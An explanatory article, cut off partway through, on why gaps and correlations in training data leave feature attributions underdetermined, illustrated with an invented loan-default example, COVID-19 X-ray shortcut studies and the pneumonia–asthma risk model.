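# How missing feature combinations in training data limit what feature attributions can tell you

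## What is a feature attribution, and when does a dataset cover a combination?

A feature attribution is a set of signed numbers that divides a machine-learning model's prediction among the model's inputs. For example, if a bank's model estimates that an applicant has an 88% chance of defaulting on a loan, an attribution shows how much of that estimate comes from the applicant's income, how much from a missed payment last year, and so on. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the uses of such methods include debugging a model, justifying its predictions and discovering new knowledge.

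Training data seldom contains every combination of feature values. The model still returns a prediction for a combination missing from the data, and an attribution may depend on that prediction without any sign that it does.

A feature is a measured property of an input, such as a column in a table or a region of an image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the features of a text may be tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The model is a function that takes the feature values and outputs a number.

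### A loan book with an empty cell

Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans. The lender has two features for each borrower: whether they were employed or self-employed, and whether they had missed a payment on an earlier debt. It also knows whether each borrower defaulted. In this invented example, the loans fall into three groups of equal size.

| Employment | Missed payment | Share of loans | Defaulted | Log-odds of default |
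|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | No | one third | 12% | −2 |
| Self-employed | No | one third | 50% | 0 |
| Employed | Yes | one third | 88% | +2 |
| Self-employed | Yes | none | unknown | unknown |

The last row is empty because the lender refused every self-employed applicant with a missed payment, so none of them had a loan to repay or default on.

The right-hand column gives the default rates as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability p has log-odds log(p/(1−p)). UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* uses a probability of 0.8 as an example, for which the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the log-odds are about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and probabilities equally far above and below 50% have log-odds of equal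 size and opposite sign.

Log-odds suit attributions because effects can be added without pushing the probability below 0% or above 100%. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a borrower's probability from 12% to 50%, adding another 2 raises it to 88%, and a third 2 would raise it only to 98%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for outcomes with two possible values, relies on this by treating the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features.

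### From weights to attributions

One weighted sum that reproduces the three filled rows is

log-odds of default = −2 + 2 × (self-employed) + 4 × (missed payment),

where each feature equals 1 if it applies to the borrower and 0 if it does not. In a linear model like this one, the attribution of a feature is its weight times the change in its value from some reference. Take an employed borrower with a missed payment, and let the reference be an employed borrower without one. The missed payment receives 4 × (1 − 0) = +4. Employment status receives 2 × (0 − 0) = 0, since the two people do not differ in it. The attributions add up to 4, which is exactly the gap between the two predictions, +2 and −2.

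Attributions depend on the reference. A common choice is the average of each feature over the data. For this reference, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. A third of the borrowers in the loan book are self-employed and a third have a missed payment, so both means are 1/3. The same employed borrower now gets 4 × (1 − 1/3) = +2.67 for the missed payment and 2 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.67 for not being self-employed. These sum to +2, the difference between the borrower's log-odds and the loan book's average of 0. The earlier attributions are also correct, but they are relative to a particular other person rather than the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices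 of this kind, and that people who publish attributions should state them.

A nonlinear model has no single weight for each feature that we can use as its attribution. Shapley values and other methods provide rules for dividing the output among the features, and these rules can produce different attributions.

These are all local attributions, because they concern a single borrower. A global attribution summarises a feature's role across the whole model, usually over a dataset. Chen and colleagues, for instance, rank features by the average magnitude of their local attributions. With the averages as reference, the missed-payment feature receives −1.33 for each borrower without a missed payment and +2.67 for each borrower with one. Its average magnitude is 1.78, against 0.89 for self-employment. The ranking uses magnitudes because the signed values average to zero, but this means that readers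 can't tell from the global score whether a missed payment raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Reading the sign

A positive attribution means that the feature pushed the chosen output up, relative to the reference, so anyone reporting the number has to state which output they chose. The loan model's output is the log-odds of default. Repayment is the only other outcome, and its log-odds are the same number with the sign reversed, because log((1−p)/p) = −log(p/(1−p)). An attribution of +4 towards "default" is therefore equivalent to −4 towards "repay". An analyst who writes that the missed payment counts for default and also counts against repayment has reported the same finding twice.

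When a model has more than two classes, only the differences between a feature's attributions for each class are informative. Such a model typically computes a score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the lender distinguished three outcomes, and a missed payment added 1 to the score for "repays on time", 3 to "repays late" and 5 to "defaults". All three attributions are positive, yet the missed payment makes repayment on time less likely because it raises the other two scores by more. It favours default over repayment on time by 4, and default over late repayment by 2.

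Researchers have known this for a decade. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) pointed out that an input contributing equally to all classes has no effect after softmax, and proposed subtracting the average over classes. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) showed how large the distortion can get in images. It compared two classifiers built on the same image network that gave identical predictions for every input and differed only by a shift common to all classes. On grids of several pictures, the share of a class's positive attribution that fell on the picture showing that class was 65.7% for one classifier and 11.9% for the other. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) removes the ambiguity by subtracting one class's attribution map from another's. It also notes that in a two-class model with a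 single output, like the lender's, that output already compares the two classes.

### Three claims in one number

Even with the reference and the classes settled, a reader can take +4 for a missed payment in three ways.

As a claim about the model, an attribution of 4 to a missed payment means that the formula's output rises by 4 when someone changes the missed-payment entry from 0 to 1. Anyone with access to the model can check this by making the change. As a claim about the data, it means that among the lender's employed borrowers, 88% of those with a missed payment defaulted, compared with 12% of those without. Checking this requires only the loan records. As a claim about the world, it means that an employed borrower's risk would have been lower if the payment had arrived on time. Neither the formula nor the loan records establish this. An illness might have caused both the missed payment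 and the later default, in which case paying that one bill for the borrower might change the risk very little.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these claims by defining three ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other features are known. It is causally irrelevant if setting its value by intervention would not change the outcome's distribution.

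A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of the Shapley attribution gave body mass index exactly zero. Another gave it a nonzero value because it correlates with features the model did use. The second answer is wrong as a description of the model, but defensible as a description of the information body mass index carries about mortality in that population.

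Drawing conclusions about the world from the data is harder. A feature may cause the outcome, result from it, or share a hidden cause with it. As *Feature salience* (2026) explains, a model can use all of these associations equally well, and an attribution computed from the model cannot distinguish them. *FADO* (2026) describes a randomised marketing dataset in which a standard attribution tool highlighted a leak of the outcome into the features. A leaked feature can predict the outcome very well without influencing what customers do. Even when a feature does have a causal effect, changing it in reality may change other features too, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns. For example, a self-employed applicant who takes a salaried job will probably have a different income as well, but an analyst who edits the employment column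 changes only that column.

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about relationships in the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers in and around business research that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, two popular attribution tools, and judged that 42.5% did this. In the leading journals the figure was 16.1%.

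The claims sometimes coincide. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if chance alone assigns a feature's value, as in a randomised trial, and can produce every value in question, the feature is statistically irrelevant on its own exactly when it is causally irrelevant. They also prove that the same features are irrelevant to the model and in the data if, among other conditions, the outcome follows the model's function exactly and each feature still varies once the others are fixed. Both results require certain values to be possible, and the second requires them to be possible alongside particular values of the other features.

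### Combinations, coverage and support

A combination is a specific value for each of two or more features, such as "self-employed and has missed a payment". Each combination is one cell in a table that lists every possibility.

Coverage describes which combinations occur in a dataset, and how often. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, call a combination covered if the number of matching rows reaches a chosen threshold; they mention about 30 rows as a rule of thumb. Their definition allows a combination to leave some features unspecified, so a general combination can have many matching rows while a more specific one has none. In the lender's data, a third of the loans went to self-employed people and a third to people with a missed payment. If the two features were unrelated, about one loan in nine would show both, but none does. Someone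 who inspected the columns one at a time would find nothing unusual.

Combinatorial coverage is a score for the whole dataset. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in the data. For the lender's two features, coverage is 100% for single values and 75% for pairs.

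The word "valid" matters because some cells are empty for good reason. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of teenagers with graduate degrees, and they leave it to a domain expert to decide which gaps are harmless. A gap for self-employed people with a missed payment is not harmless, because such people exist and apply for loans.

The number of missing combinations grows quickly as features are added. Twenty yes/no features have 760 possible pairs of values, which a moderately large dataset may well cover, but they have over a million possible complete rows, and most datasets contain only a small fraction of those.

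Support is the set of inputs that the process behind the data can produce. A combination that turns up once in 10,000 loans is in the support even if a sample of 3,000 loans misses it, and a larger sample would probably find it. The lender's fourth cell, self-employed people with a missed payment, is in the support of the applications but not in the support of the loans, because the lending rule excludes them. The cell would still be empty if the lender made another million loans under the same rule.

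## Why can the data not settle an attribution when a combination is missing?

Training compares a model's predictions with the outcomes recorded in the dataset. Two models that give the same prediction for every row therefore fit equally well, whatever they predict for other inputs. If an attribution depends on those other predictions, the two models can have different attributions, and the dataset gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

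### Two features that always occur together

Suppose the lender adds a column for whether a creditor sent the borrower a reminder letter. Creditors send a letter after every missed payment and at no other time, so the two columns agree in every row. The lender fits the model

log-odds of default = −2 + 2 × (self-employed) + a × (missed payment) + b × (reminder letter).

Every borrower has either both a missed payment and a letter, or neither, so the last two terms add either a + b or 0. Employed borrowers with a missed payment have log-odds of +2 and those without have −2, so a + b must equal 4. Any a and b with that sum fit the loans equally well.

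| Weight on missed payment | Weight on letter | Log-odds with both | With a missed payment only | With a letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −3 | +2 | +5 | −5 |

The log-odds in the table are for employed borrowers. If the reference is an employed borrower with neither a missed payment nor a letter, the attributions for a borrower with both are the weights. The letter's attribution is then +4, +2, 0 or −3, depending on the model. Someone reading the last model's attributions might conclude that reminder letters prevent defaults, although this model makes the same prediction as the others for every borrower in the loan book.

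More loans of the same kind would not help us determine the weights a and b. If we increase a by some amount t and reduce b by t, the prediction changes by t × (missed payment − reminder letter), which is zero whenever the two columns are equal. The training error is therefore the same for every pair of weights that adds up to 4.

A training method still has to choose one pair of weights, and it does so by its own rule. A common rule penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours (2, 2), because 2² + 2² = 8 while the other pairs in the table give 16 or 58. Whatever decides a model's output where the data do not is called inductive bias. Here, the attribution of +2 to the letter comes from the penalty, and the loans determine only the joint attribution of +4 to the two features.

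### One empty cell

The original loan table has a smaller gap, since it lacks only self-employed borrowers with a missed payment. It includes borrowers with either feature alone, so each feature varies without the other. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the two features, the three filled cells determine all three numbers in the formula (−2, 2 and 4). This additive model predicts log-odds of +4 for the missing combination, a default rate of 98%.

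The loans do not show that the log-odds are a weighted sum, however. Here is a rival model with one more term:

log-odds of default = −2 + 2 × (self-employed) + 4 × (missed payment) − 12 × (self-employed) × (missed payment).

The product in the last term is 1 only for a self-employed borrower with a missed payment. It is zero in every row of the training data, so the −12 never affects the fit.

| Employment | Missed payment | Log-odds in the loans | Additive model | Rival model |
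|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | No | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Self-employed | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employed | Yes | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Self-employed | Yes | unknown | +4 | −8 |

For a self-employed person, a missed payment adds 4 to the log-odds of default in the additive model. In the rival model it subtracts 8, which lowers the probability of default from 50% to about 0.03%. The effect has opposite signs in the two models, yet both match every training row exactly. Testing on held-out loans can't distinguish them either, because those loans were selected by the same lending rule and also include no self-employed borrowers with a missed payment.

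Nobody at the bank would believe the rival, because missed payments are a sign of financial trouble and it would be very strange if they made self-employed people almost certain to repay. But this objection comes from what people know about debt, and nothing in the loan records supports it. Background knowledge also may not rule out a less extreme rival. Replacing the −12 with −3 means a missed payment adds 1 for the self-employed, which gives them a 73% default rate. That could be true, because self-employed people have irregular incomes and a late payment might mean only that a client was slow to pay. A loan officer who confidently rejects −8 may have no idea whether +1 or +4 is closer to the truth.

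The loan data can't determine the interaction between the two features, which is the effect of a missed payment among the self-employed minus its effect among the employed. Calculating it requires the log-odds in all four cells, and the lender has them for only three. The additive model sets the interaction to zero by assumption.

Some attributions do not depend on the missing combination. If we compare an employed borrower with a missed payment to an employed borrower without one, both models attribute +4 to the missed payment, because the training data include both combinations. Attribution methods differ in how often they use combinations missing from the data.

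### How many models fit?

The same argument works for models that are not formulas with weights. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) makes it for neural networks that classify pictures. Suppose the pictured objects have three possible colours and three possible shapes, which makes nine combinations, but the training set contains only three. The first colour always comes with the first shape and label 1, the second colour with the second shape and label 2, and so on. A network can learn to label images by colour or by shape, and either way it will label every training image correctly.

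The proof considers the set of all models that make no errors on a given dataset. The dataset's error is an average of the errors on its combinations, none of which can be negative, so a model is perfect overall only if it is perfect on each combination. Each combination in the data therefore removes the models that make errors on it, while a missing combination removes none. Models that use only colour would be perfect on all nine combinations if the labels went by colour, so they are perfect on the three in the training set. The same is true of models that use only shape.

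No model can be both a colour model and a shape model, because on an image with the first colour and the second shape, a colour model must answer 1 and a shape model must answer 2. The training set contains no such image. An accurate attribution would give all the credit to colour in a colour model and all of it to shape in a shape model.

Six combinations are missing and each could receive any of three labels, so there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill in the table without a training error. Labelling by colour is one of these and labelling by shape is another, while the other 727 follow neither rule. This argument does not establish which of them training will produce, but Scimeca and colleagues found in experiments that networks consistently learn some solutions rather than others.

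Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that such models can differ in how much importance they assign to the same features. The set of these models is usually defined as every model whose expected error exceeds that of a chosen reference model by no more than a chosen tolerance. The lender's two models belong in the same set even if the tolerance is zero, because they differ only on a kind of borrower that never appears among the loans, so their expected errors on loans are identical.

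In practice researchers use a small positive tolerance and train many models. Spieker and colleagues did this with models that predict what a car will do from the positions and movements of the objects around it. They kept models that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance, which left all 100 boosted-tree models and 32 of the 116 graph neural networks. They report significant disagreement between the models' explanations. Since the models of each type differed only in the random choices made during training, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the disagreement comes from missing combinations and how much from ordinary noise. The distinction matters because more data of the same kind would reduce the noise but wouldn't supply the missing combinations.

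### Main effects and interactions

The rival model contains the term 4 × (missed payment), but a missed payment subtracts 8 for the self-employed. We need a rule to define the overall effect of a missed payment in this model.

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is one such rule. It writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair of features, and so on for larger groups. More than one set of pieces gives the same total, because we can move part of a main effect into an interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows one function written in four ways that suggest contradictory readings. To make the pieces unique, the functional ANOVA requires each one to average to zero over each of its own features, so the interaction contains only what the main effects cannot express.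 Taking these averages requires a weighting of the inputs, which sets how much each combination counts.

Lengerich and colleagues illustrate the rule with the logical operations AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is. When the four combinations of inputs have equal weight, the two operations split as follows.

| Operation | Average output | Effect of changing one input from 0 to 1 | Interaction if the inputs are equal | Interaction if they differ |
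|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign. If the two inputs are equal in every row of a dataset, AND and OR give identical outputs, 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1. An analyst with this dataset can't determine even the sign of the interaction.

We apply the same rule to the loans, with equal weight on the four cells. In the additive model, the average log-odds are (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for people with a missed payment and (−2 + 0)/2 = −1 for people without one, so the effect of a missed payment is +4. In the rival model, the averages are (2 − 8)/2 = −3 and −1, so the effect is −2.

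The result is different if we weight each cell by its share of the loans. Each of the three filled cells then has a weight of one third, and the empty cell has a weight of zero. The interaction must average to zero among the self-employed, and only one self-employed cell has any weight, so the interaction is zero in that cell. For the same reason, it is zero in the only weighted cell with a missed payment. It must also average to zero among the employed, so it is zero in the remaining filled cell. In the empty cell it can take any value. Both models therefore reduce to −2 + 2 × (self-employed) + 4 × (missed payment) on the observed cells, and the effect of a missed payment is +4 in both.

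| Weight on the four cells | Missed payment, additive model | Missed payment, rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +4 | −2 |
| Halfway between equal and loan shares | +4 | −0.5 |
| Loan shares | +4 | +4 |

Lengerich and colleagues state that their method gives a unique split only if the distribution of the features is non-degenerate. The loan shares violate this condition because one cell has no weight. The violation is more severe when a missed payment and a reminder letter always occur together, because even the main effects are then not unique.

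Weighting by the loan shares makes the two models agree. The rival's +4 describes the loans correctly, but it leaves out the part of the model that was never tested on them. A reader who sees +4 would not guess that the rival counts a missed payment strongly in favor of a self-employed applicant. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weighting is the true distribution of the data, which people seldom know. The lender has two candidates, the distribution of loans and the distribution of applications. Applications include self-employed people with a missed payment, so their distribution gives the fourth cell some weight, and the effect then depends on a prediction that has never been checked against a loan.

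The same problem occurs in real datasets. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, with latitude and longitude among the features. The interaction between the two, read directly from the trees, placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Each latitude and each longitude there also occurs on land, but the combination does not occur in the housing data. After the functional ANOVA moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the main effects, the high ocean prices disappeared from the interaction. The model did not change, so it would still predict the same price for a house at sea.

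They also studied models trained to imitate COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weighting. The paper is inconsistent about whether their signs also changed. It says in one sentence that they occasionally did and in another that they did not.

### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Attributions often reach the public as a ranking of the most important features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that three reasonable demands on such a ranking can conflict. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model under consideration. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

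The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and another model gives more importance to the second. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. The ranking is therefore not faithful to the model that gives more importance to the lower-ranked feature.

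The lender's two models conflict in this way when the four cells are weighted equally. The additive model has effects of +4 for a missed payment and +2 for self-employment, and the rival has −2 and −4. A missed payment has the larger effect in the additive model and self-employment has the larger effect in the rival, so no single ranking by size is faithful to both. When the cells are weighted by loan share, a missed payment ranks first in both models. The theorem uses importances that are never negative, so it covers only rankings by size and not the change in sign of a missed payment's effect.

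Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. This is good evidence that their conclusion follows from their assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a particular dataset. They go too far in the paper's summary when they say that ranking collinear (strongly correlated) features "reduces to a coin flip", because correlation alone is not enough to make models disagree.

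The paper's experiments show this. In a breast cancer dataset whose features describe cell nuclei, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, no correlated pair was unstable, although the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

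The best argument for the assumption applies to interchangeable features, meaning two columns that we can swap without changing the distribution of the data. If a model relies more on one of them, swapping those two inputs gives a model that has the same expected error but relies more on the other. This argument doesn't use correlation. To conclude that ordinary training produces models of both kinds, Caraker and colleagues must also show that training gives the two features unequal importance, and they acknowledge that their argument for this step is informal.

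They list several ways out of the theorem, and these differ in how much they help.

A lack of correlation doesn't help rank two features whose effects are exactly equal, because random variation will put one ahead in one sample and the other ahead in the next. In the paper's simulations, features with equal effects swapped places about half the time at correlations of both 0.5 and 0.99.

Unequal effects can stop the swaps, but it is hard to know how unequal they must be. At a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the two coefficients was enough. At 0.95, the swap rate was still 27% with a difference of 1.0. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one table in the paper gives a swap rate of 48% and another gives zero.

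The boosted-tree library XGBoost gave identical feature rankings in 50 runs with all random sampling of rows and columns switched off. But when each run used a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable again. Fixing the procedure makes a ranking repeatable, but the choice between two equally good features is still arbitrary.

*A built-in preference.* A training method that always favours certain features will rank them consistently. The ranking then reflects the preference.

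Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the importances and reporting a tie where no clear order emerges. In simulated data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of swaps from 16–19% to 3–4%. Other cases can take many more models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the rate was still 30% with 25 models, and by the paper's formula, it would take about 120 to bring it down to 5%. Averaging also can't correct a bias that all the models share. If the lender trained a thousand additive models on its loans, every one would add 4 for a self-employed applicant's missed payment, so the average would be stable at 4.

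The paper's estimates of how common and how severe the problem is need careful reading. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of retrained models. Because one such pair is enough for a dataset to count, the figure rises with the number of features, from 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% for the rest. The paper also says that the lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the others at any positive correlation. It doesn't derive this claim, which can't be right in general. If two features are interchangeable and their correlation is below 1, with enough data the lasso has a single best solution, which must give them equal weights.

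High correlation is a different problem from a missing combination, because more rows can make up for it. In the paper's formula for a linear model with two features of equal variance, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of rows and ρ the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the lender would need ten times as many rows as with uncorrelated features to reach the same precision, and at 0.99 a hundred times as many. More rows help in these cases because the features still differ in some of them. At a correlation of exactly 1, as with the missed payment and the reminder letter, no number of rows is enough.

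An empty cell can occur at much lower correlations. Self-employment and missed payments have a correlation of only −0.5 in the loan book. Caraker and colleagues' proposed workflow starts with pairs whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value, so it would miss this pair.

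## How do sampling and confounding create misleading relationships?

The lender's loan book has an empty cell because its loan officers refused every self-employed applicant with a missed payment. Combinations can also be missing for other reasons, and the reason determines whether more data would help.

| Cause of the gap | Example | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Method of collection | One archive supplies the X-rays of sick patients and another supplies those of healthy patients | No |
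| Earlier decision | The lender refuses self-employed applicants with a missed payment | No, as long as the rule is in force |
| Chance | A rare kind of borrower happens not to appear among 3,000 loans | Yes |
| Impossibility | A borrower has never had a debt but has missed a payment on one | No, because there is nothing to find |

If a combination has probability p and the rows are independent, a sample of n rows misses it by chance with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 loans has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 3,000 loans, but only a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000. The lender would need about 300,000 loans to expect 30 such rows, the rule of thumb for coverage that Asudeh and colleagues mention.

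The same calculation can rule out chance. If self-employment and missed payments were unrelated, one loan in nine would show both. The probability that 100 loans would include no such borrower is (8/9)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 130,000. A gap this unlikely is a reason to check how the rows got into the dataset.

Even good decisions can leave gaps in the data. Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, gave the example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. Because none of these patients go without aspirin, nobody can use the hospital's records to estimate what would happen if one did.

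An impossible combination is different because it has no true default rate to compare with the model's prediction. An attribution that uses this prediction describes a borrower who can't exist. Telling whether a combination is impossible takes some care. For example, a reminder letter without a missed payment never occurs in the lender's data, but a creditor could send one by mistake.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

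In 2020, many research groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. The disease was new and training images were scarce (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) observed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many groups had taken their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another.

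They built a dataset of this kind to study the consequences. The negatives came from an archive of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites. The NIH archive dates from 2017, so adding more images from it could not have supplied any COVID-19 cases.

DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding. A confounder is a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome, and so creates an association between them. Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, give the example of wealth and social position in a study of a medicine. Wealthier patients may be more likely to get the medicine and healthier for other reasons, which makes the medicine look better than it is. In the X-ray dataset, the confounder is the source of the image,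 which affects how the image looks and, because of how the researchers assembled the data, also determines the diagnosis.

The two sources differed in several visible ways. Radiographers put a marker on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of marker differed between the sources. The patients' shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive images. A network could therefore separate the two groups by signs of disease in the lungs, by the markers, or by the position of the shoulders. The dataset had almost no images that would distinguish these possibilities, such as images of healthy lungs with a GitHub-style marker.

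DeGrave and colleagues made some of these missing images by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network was also using other parts of the image. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more.

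In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log-odds by about 6.5. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could rely on markers and shoulders but not how often it did. Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, frequently highlighted the markers, the image edges and the diaphragm, and in some images they also highlighted the lungs.

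The networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The networks' AUCs were above 0.99 on held-out images from the sources used in training but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other sources, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

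These figures cover two training sets. In the second, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives came from several, over a different period. This set seemed safer because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, but networks trained on it also did much worse on images from outside the set.

The researchers tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The datasets also defined positive cases differently, which could matter because some patients with a positive laboratory test have no visible disease in their lungs. But the performance gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

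Models are often trained to ignore differences between sources so that they work at new hospitals. This fails here because the source and the diagnosis coincide, so removing all information about the source would also remove all information about the diagnosis. Collecting different data would help more. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek recommend having every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

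### Why a test at another hospital can miss the problem

A model can do well at a new hospital without detecting disease, because the new hospital's data can contain the same misleading association. For example, if men make up a larger share of the positive cases than of the negative cases at both the original and new hospitals, a network that recognises men would do better than guessing at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to identify a patient's sex from X-rays at one set of hospitals could still do it well at another. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both of their datasets.

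They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. The measured drop in performance accounts for about half of the total. The rest of the argument is less certain, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that both datasets share.

These findings concern models from 2020. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues later retrained ten published models on 20,515 X-ray examinations, 8,337 of them positive for COVID-19, from a national database of UK hospitals (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, 2024). They held out all data from Leeds-area hospitals for testing.

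| Test images | Range of AUC across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Held-out images from the UK database | 0.63–0.75 |
| Leeds | 0.65–0.78 |
| Granada, Spain | 0.59–0.71 |

The models did about as well in Leeds as on held-out images from the database, but much worse on both than in many of the original papers, which had reported AUCs above 0.90. We would expect this if the original models owed much of their performance to differences between sources. The labels may also have lowered the scores. Harkness and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before it and 28 days after it, so some positive images probably show no disease. The hospital in Granada used a window of only 24 hours, which makes its lower scores hard to interpret.

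Better data did not remove all the shortcuts. The best model's attribution maps still highlighted written annotations and heart monitor wires. Harkness and colleagues cropped the images to the area around the lungs, but this made the models slightly worse in the UK, and wires and tubes were still visible. Cropping also cannot remove differences that affect the whole image, such as contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that these differences can be shortcuts.

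### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which doctors' decisions created the gap. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death.

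This pattern was really in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they could not tell which similar errors the networks had also learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate effect for each feature and for a few pairs of features. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but did not confirm it.

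Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care and gives everyone else ordinary care.

| Asthma | Care | Death rate | Log-odds of death | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 10% | −2.20 | Yes |
| Yes | Intensive | 5% | −2.94 | Yes |
| Yes | Ordinary | 20% | −1.39 | No |
| No | Intensive | unknown | unknown | No |

A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. Relative to a patient without asthma, the attribution for asthma in log-odds is −2.944 − (−2.197), or about −0.75.

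This attribution is right for predicting deaths under current care. If the hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma next year under the same policy, it should expect about 50 of them to die. The attribution is also right about cause and effect in a limited sense, because asthma lowers the death rate at this hospital by getting patients into intensive care.

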